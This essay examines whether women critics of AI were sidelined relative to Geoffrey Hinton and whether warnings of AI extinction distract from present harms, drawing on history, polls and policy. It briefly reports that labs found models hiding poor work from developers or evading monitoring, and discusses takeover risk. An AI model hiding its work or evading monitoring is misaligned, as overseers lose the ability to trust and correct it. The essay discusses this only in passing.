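Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that a machine might pursue a purpose its builders had given it but did not actually want, and act too fast for them to intervene. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, published a refutation in the same journal within months. He argued that a machine has no will and only carries out the intentions of its programmers. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with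 Turing, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better ones. He said it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

These warnings came from eminent men and had little effect on how researchers built AI. Yudkowsky, who has no degree, took up the subject around 2000 and wrote about it mostly online. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a bestseller, and the following year Elon Musk gave $10 million to research on the problem. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, brought the warning into the field's mainstream, but many of his colleagues remained dismissive. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, a month before Hinton resigned,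 a reporter read out Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed.

Hinton was late by this measure as well. In 2015 he told *The New Yorker* that he did not expect machines to surpass people before 2070, and that he continued his research because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". In 2023 he acknowledged that "a few people believed" it could happen sooner. O'Neil mentions none of them, so her readers could think the fear of takeover was something the industry's leaders had invented that spring.

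Her word "hypothetical" was fair in August 2023, and it still is for takeover, which has not happened. It is less accurate for the behaviour Wiener described, because by 2026 laboratories were reporting models that hid poor work from their developers or evaded monitoring.

### Whether anyone listened to the women

The earlier critics were not entirely ignored. Thousands of people signed the petition for Gebru, and companies improved their face-analysis programs after Buolamwini's audits. In 2020 IBM withdrew from general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its system. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) had a chapter on algorithmic discrimination. O'Neil reports that at a closed-door meeting in the summer of 2023, Buolamwini told President Biden about Robert Williams's arrest. In its coverage of Hinton's exit, VentureBeat named Gebru and Mitchell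 among those who had been raising alarms.

The women lacked influence over decisions. The blueprint was not binding. In May 2023, O'Brien reports, the White House invited the chief executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss AI's risks with Vice President Kamala Harris. In July it settled for commitments that companies could abandon without penalty. Google had removed both leaders of its ethics team. O'Neil's premise holds if "sidelined" means that the women could speak to people in power but could not make them act.

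### Why Hinton got the attention

The women's evidence was stronger than Hinton's in one respect, because they had measured harms and he was predicting one. But several things besides sex and race set him apart. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and he was turning against his own invention. He was also warning of a danger to everyone, when millions of people had just tried ChatGPT. Yudkowsky, also a white man, had given much the same warning for two decades without comparable acclaim. Prestige explains more of Hinton's reception than sex alone can. The two are hard to separate, however, since only three of the more than seventy Turing Award winners by then were women.

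Journalists do quote women less than men. Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández (2026), in *¿Quién puede hablar sobre inteligencia artificial?*, counted 529 people quoted or cited in stories about AI in two Spanish newspapers during the first half of 2025. Women made up 26.8 percent of them, close to their 29 percent share across all Spanish news. Their share was 18.9 percent in stories filed under technology and 40.4 percent in those about education. So the press quoted women less on AI mainly because it quotes them less on everything, and less still on technical subjects.

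The imbalance is not inevitable. ANU's *New research shows men still outnumber women as experts in science news* (2026) reports that women's share of the people quoted in Australian science news rose from 20 percent in earlier studies to 45 percent in 2018–22. But when the New York Times listed the people behind the modern AI movement in December 2023, it named no women, as The Conversation pointed out.

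Employment also affects who gets quoted. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of the same newspaper's AI articles from early 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The articles usually presented critics from outside the industry as sceptics, even when they had expertise. Gebru, Whittaker and Mitchell had all lost their places at Google by then, so a newspaper that favoured insiders would have passed them over for that reason alone. A company that dismisses its critics can make newspapers less likely to quote them, whatever their sex.

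### Who fears extinction

Chowdhury told O'Neil that the people who fear extinction tend to be wealthy, white or male. She is largely right about men among the extinction statement's best-known supporters, since twelve of the fifteen notable signatories named in the press release are men. The other three are Dawn Song, a computer security researcher; Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia; and Marian Croak, a Black engineer whom Google had put in charge of its responsible-AI work in February 2021, after Gebru's dismissal. But most senior people in AI are men, so almost any list of them would also be mostly men.

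Among the American public, however, 43 percent of women and 36 percent of men expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026). Beatrice Magistro, Sophie Borwein and colleagues asked about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Women were more inclined to say they do, averaging 4.87 on a ten-point scale compared with 4.38 for men, ScienceBlog reports. Caltech, where one of the researchers works, attributes the gap partly to women's greater aversion to risk and partly to differences in exposure to the technology.

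Those questions were about AI in general. Others come closer to the division between present harms and takeover:

| Survey | Finding |
|---|---|
| Grutzik (2025), in *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* | 54% of women and 43% of men in Maryland were very concerned about police use of face recognition |
| *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) | Women were 51% of those who named loss of human agency as a risk of AI, and 46% of those who named bias |
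| Travis M., in *Study Report* | Women were slightly more concerned on average across 16 issues, including both bias and superintelligence |

None of these results fits the idea that women worry about bias while men worry about machines taking control. In the Maryland poll that Grutzik analysed, women were also more concerned than men about jobs, by 67 to 50 percent. But loss of human agency can mean something milder than takeover, and the sample behind *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* can't be used to estimate how many women fear extinction. The effect Travis M. found was small, and all the demographic traits in the study together explained only 8 percent of the variation in concern.

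Fear of extinction has also spread well beyond the industry. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27 percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, though only 6 percent of the voters placed AI among their two most important issues. The 27 percent are too many people for most of them to be wealthy insiders, so Chowdhury's description fits the people who made headlines in May 2023 much better than the people who share their fear.

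### What being first can support

Whoever first publishes a sound warning deserves credit for it, so reporters who presented Hinton as the first insider to speak out owed Gebru and Mitchell a correction. But the date of the first warning doesn't change the size of a risk, which depends on how likely the harm is and how many people it would affect.

The best reply is that the women's record is a reason to ask them what will go wrong when a police force or a welfare office buys its next system. There is also reason to suspect that listeners have undervalued their advice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads people to believe a speaker less than they should. Anyone who has discounted Gebru's word in this way should now give it more weight, as much as her evidence supports.

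This reply justifies more trust in the women, but it does not make takeover less likely. Gebru's doubts about takeover depend partly on her view of what language models can do, the part of her 2021 paper that has held up worst. The same correction for prejudice would apply to Croak and Song, who signed the extinction statement.

The women's experience bears on takeover in one way that O'Neil does not develop. Whittaker told Fast Company that raising concerns works only if the people who raise them are safe, and that colleagues who stay silent help create a workplace that punishes those who speak up. An employee who discovers that a powerful model is deceiving its developers would need the protection that Gebru lacked when she wrote about bias.

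## Replies since August 2023: does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

O'Neil's article later circulated in teaching lists, research libraries and forum threads. Other writers kept making the argument without citing it. In February 2026, *Warnings Ignored*, a blog post for Black History Month, compared Gebru's work with a 20,000-word essay on catastrophic risk by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The blogger complained that men like Amodei predict doom but keep releasing the systems.

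Researchers who tested the reasoning also addressed the argument in general, mainly its claim that attention to existential risk takes attention, money or law-making away from present harms. This distraction argument matters to O'Neil's conclusion because it could justify putting present harms first even if a machine takeover is a real danger.

### Meanings of "existential"

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "existential". O'Neil called the effect of racism and sexism on real people an existential concern, and Whittaker used the word in a similar way. In an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that AI already threatens or harms the existence of low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and many others. She argued that waiting for a threat that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the threats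 to everyone else don't matter until then.

Vice President Harris took up this usage in London on 1 November 2023, as Britain's AI Safety Summit opened. She described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father wrongly imprisoned after a biased facial recognition match. In each case she asked whether the harm was not existential for that person or their family. She also said that AI could endanger humanity's existence and that both kinds of threat demanded action.

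Using the word this way makes listeners judge a harm from the position of the person who suffers it, and counters the habit of calling something an emergency only when it reaches the powerful. But it hides differences in scale and in the chance of recovery. A court can free a wrongly imprisoned man and compensate him, however inadequately, while extinction leaves nobody to compensate. Whittaker's objection is fair against anyone who proposes to wait, but weaker against people who want to prepare for a takeover now, since a takeover would kill low-wage workers too.

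Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that writers on both sides use "existential" loosely. In her book *Unmasking AI* (2023), Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without distinguishing them. Yoshua Bengio, who fears a takeover, treats "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Swoboda and colleagues suggest keeping "existential" for extinction. That definition is simple, but it excludes a tyranny from which humanity could never recover, which the philosopher Toby Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Gebru's fears about a few companies controlling AI are also closer to such a tyranny than to extinction.

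The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh offers a way to connect the two concerns. In a 2024 paper, she distinguished "decisive" existential risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" existential risk. Accumulative risk builds over years as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption worsen one another and weaken a society's institutions, until the society collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have since asked how researchers might place today's biased algorithms and a future loss of control on "a common continuum of power asymmetry and loss of human agency".

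Unlike Harris's and Whittaker's, Kasirzadeh's use of "existential risk" keeps the concern for humanity as a whole, and it still gives present harms a part in that risk. But it requires strong evidence that these harms compound and that societies would fail to recover, because societies have lived through a great deal of discrimination and surveillance without collapsing permanently. Without such evidence, almost any harm could qualify as an existential risk.

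### The distraction argument in premises

Because critics had made the distraction argument mostly in newspapers, blogs and interviews, Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it from those sources. In their version, talk of existential risk affects investment, public debate and legislation, and these effects distract from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

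| Supposed effect | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear |
| Executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Executives did so in the tobacco and energy industries too, usually by playing risks down |
| Companies turn the discussion towards the future | Companies also react to present harms: Google withdrew an image generator in 2024 over inaccurate and biased pictures |
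| Politicians legislate for future systems | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The reply about investment is the most convincing, because ChatGPT came first and would have attracted investment without anyone mentioning extinction. The tobacco comparison is weaker. Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of AI companies say theirs is, so the older cases are little help in judging what they gain by saying so. The Google example is weaker still, since a company can apologise to customers for biased pictures and talk to legislators about superintelligence in the same month.

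California's politicians have turned to future dangers since the paper appeared, but they have also kept passing laws about present ones. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and in October he signed one on companion chatbots.

On the second premise, Swoboda and colleagues argue that attention and resources are not always a fixed sum, though they concede that some choices involve a real trade-off. For example, a team that spends its time removing biased and toxic text from training data reduces a present harm but may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. They conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", which means its defenders have offered too little evidence, not that no distraction occurs. One of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

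Companies can also find the distraction argument useful. Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said current problems deserve our full attention and was sceptical of predictions about future systems. Meta opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Newsom vetoed. Anyone who distrusts warnings of extinction because of executives' interests has the same reason to distrust Clegg's dismissal of those warnings.

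### Evidence on attention, money and law

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested the distraction argument most directly. They registered their plans in advance, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and published the results in *PNAS* in 2025. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried people were about different dangers.

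Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about immediate harms. Whatever they read, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is good evidence that hearing about extinction doesn't make readers stop caring about bias.

However, survey participants can express concern about everything, while editors and politicians have to choose between subjects because a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has a limited number of days. Reading a few headlines is also much less exposure than three years of news coverage. And the experiments included no legislators, funders or lobbyists, whose decisions the distraction argument is mostly about.

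In 2023, Erich Grunewald looked for effects outside the laboratory by reviewing policy, public interest and funding. Swoboda and colleagues report that he found online searches about AI ethics held steady or grew while existential risk got more attention, and that ethics organisations continued to receive money. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. The British summit concentrated on extreme risks, but Grunewald thought this was normal for an international meeting, much as climate summits concentrate on warming and leave air pollution to others.

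Grunewald's evidence shows that ethics work did not shrink during the first year, but it cannot show how much faster the work might have grown if Hinton and the others had stayed silent. The search figures measure public curiosity rather than influence over decisions.

Two decisions in 2025 did set back work on present harms. In January, President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. He objected that it held back American AI, so fear of extinction had nothing to do with it. In February, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on the most serious risks rather than on bias or freedom of speech. That is closer to what Gebru describes, because the institute grew out of the worries of 2023. But the risks the government named were mainly weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Concern for national security and a wish for fewer rules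 displaced more work on bias that year than fear of an AI takeover did.

### How far apart the researchers work

Roytburg and Miller's study of co-authorship, published in December 2025, found few links between research on AI safety and research on AI ethics. We would expect more if talk of extinction were drawing researchers away from bias. Only 9.5 percent of the papers used keywords from both fields, and the rest were split almost equally between ethics and safety. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9 percent of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent in a network with the same links but randomly assigned fields.

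They also warn that the links between the fields are fragile, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors account for 88.1 percent of the shortest routes from one field to the other. In their own comparison, with the fields assigned at random, the same authors would still account for 86.4 percent, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide. They claim that the divide has spread to policy and that international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias. But the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which they cite, discusses bias alongside loss of control.

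Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, whose study first appeared in March 2026, examined the content of more than 3,500 ethics and safety papers. Three quarters of the ethics papers never refer to safety research, and 60 percent of the safety papers never refer to ethics research. Only 59 papers seriously tried to join the two. Many of those 59 were about whose values an AI system should follow, as were the few openly hostile papers.

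A language model scored the papers, and the two researchers checked 272 of the scores by hand. They agreed with the model's scores only moderately at first. Agreement improved after they read its reasons and changed some of their own judgements, so the count of 59 is less certain than it looks.

Neither study examined funding, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list it among the possible causes of the divide that they left out. If the two fields have separate funders, both can grow without taking money from each other, but if one foundation or ministry is choosing between them, each grant to one field is money the other doesn't get. The studies show that few researchers work across the divide, which could be true in either case.

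### The exchange of September 2026

In early September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, called for AI development to slow down because it might endanger humanity. The critics answered much as they had in 2023. Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist, wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. Marcus had signed the pause letter, so the complaint no longer came only from the letter's opponents.

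Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declined to guess whether the executives were sincere, but argued that the warnings were convenient for them either way. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. That opposition may give executives a reason to want a distraction, but it also suggests that the warnings weren't distracting people, since opposition to present harms had grown through more than three years of prominent warnings about extinction.

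Gebru told WIRED that month that talk of doom is meant to distract. This is a claim about motive, so the survey experiments, which measured effects on readers, cannot refute it. She gave Duran more of her reasons in November, recalling that she had asked Musk in 2015 whether climate change was the real existential risk. He answered that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. Like Chowdhury, she attributes billionaires' interest in such dangers to privilege. She also thinks their warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does.

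The coded message is a fair reading of how some companies justify themselves, since they say that a dangerous technology is safest in their hands. The story about Musk supports her case less, because OpenAI did not yet exist when he gave that answer, unless they spoke in the last weeks of the year, and he could hardly have been promoting its products. Gebru also told Duran that OpenAI and Anthropic had stepped up the rhetoric because they were about to sell shares to the public, and were now using the rhetoric as an excuse not to sell them. Her explanation would fit whether or not the companies sold shares, so neither outcome is evidence for it.

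Two replies to the WIRED interview came from people who take extinction seriously. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, said that extinction still matters more. His resignation over a nearer danger counts against the idea that fear of a takeover makes people indifferent to what AI is doing now. The journalist Kelsey Piper replied that AI capable of improving itself would make the other harms worse. This reverses Kasirzadeh's account, in which small harms build up to a catastrophe. If Piper is right, campaigners against surveillance have their own reason to care how quickly AI systems improve, even if they doubt that these systems will ever kill anyone.

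### Liability, capture and an award

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of the largest technology companies signed a set of safety standards at the White House. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Musk, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg among those present. The standards were voluntary, like the commitments of July 2023.

The next day Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize often called the "alternative Nobel". ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) reports that the Stockholm foundation chose two women and two women-led organisations from 200 nominations. Gebru's citation in Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) is for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence" and does not mention who warned first. The award makes it harder to claim that nobody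 has recognised her, but it gives her no say over what happens in Washington.

She used the attention to press her best argument, telling Democracy Now! that AI companies market their products as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. She calls this regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. She had already discussed how AI companies shaped regulation in The Nation's *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems* (2024).

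The argument is stronger than the complaint about distraction, because it explains how talk of extinction could harm people even if it distracted nobody from present harms. Someone injured by a defective product can already sue the manufacturer, regulators can punish false advertising, and an employer that discriminates breaks the law whether or not it used software. None of these rules depends on how intelligent the software is. But if officials come to believe that AI is unlike anything before it, they will want special rules, and they will ask for advice from the people who understand the technology best, many of whom work for AI companies. Even if the companies are sincere about the risk of extinction, they can then help write new rules that replace the ones they could not control.

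The companies' requests give her some support. Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, writes in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that the companies paired their warnings with demands for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator solely for AI, and federal law that would override state laws. An exemption that lets competitors agree to slow down could improve safety. It is harder to see how overriding state laws would help prevent a takeover, and it could remove protections against present harms, since the states have written most of America's rules on deepfakes and chatbots.

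Many people who fear extinction have wanted stricter laws than the AI companies did. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement, co-sponsored the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have let the state's attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. Hinton supported it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The companies' opposition to a bill based on such fears suggests that talk of extinction is not only a way to escape liability.

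Liability also works least well against the danger Gebru doubts. It compensates people after an injury and deters companies that expect to pay. A company cannot pay for a pandemic that its model helped someone start, because the damages would exceed everything it owns, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim. Swoboda and colleagues similarly argue that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond to superintelligence. Preventing such harms takes rules that apply before anything goes wrong, such as mandatory tests.

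Rules of that kind can be added to existing liability. A law that requires a company to test its models and still lets injured people sue gives up nothing that Gebru wants to protect. But a law that gives the company immunity in return for testing would sacrifice some of what she wants to protect, as would a federal law that replaces state protections with voluntary standards.
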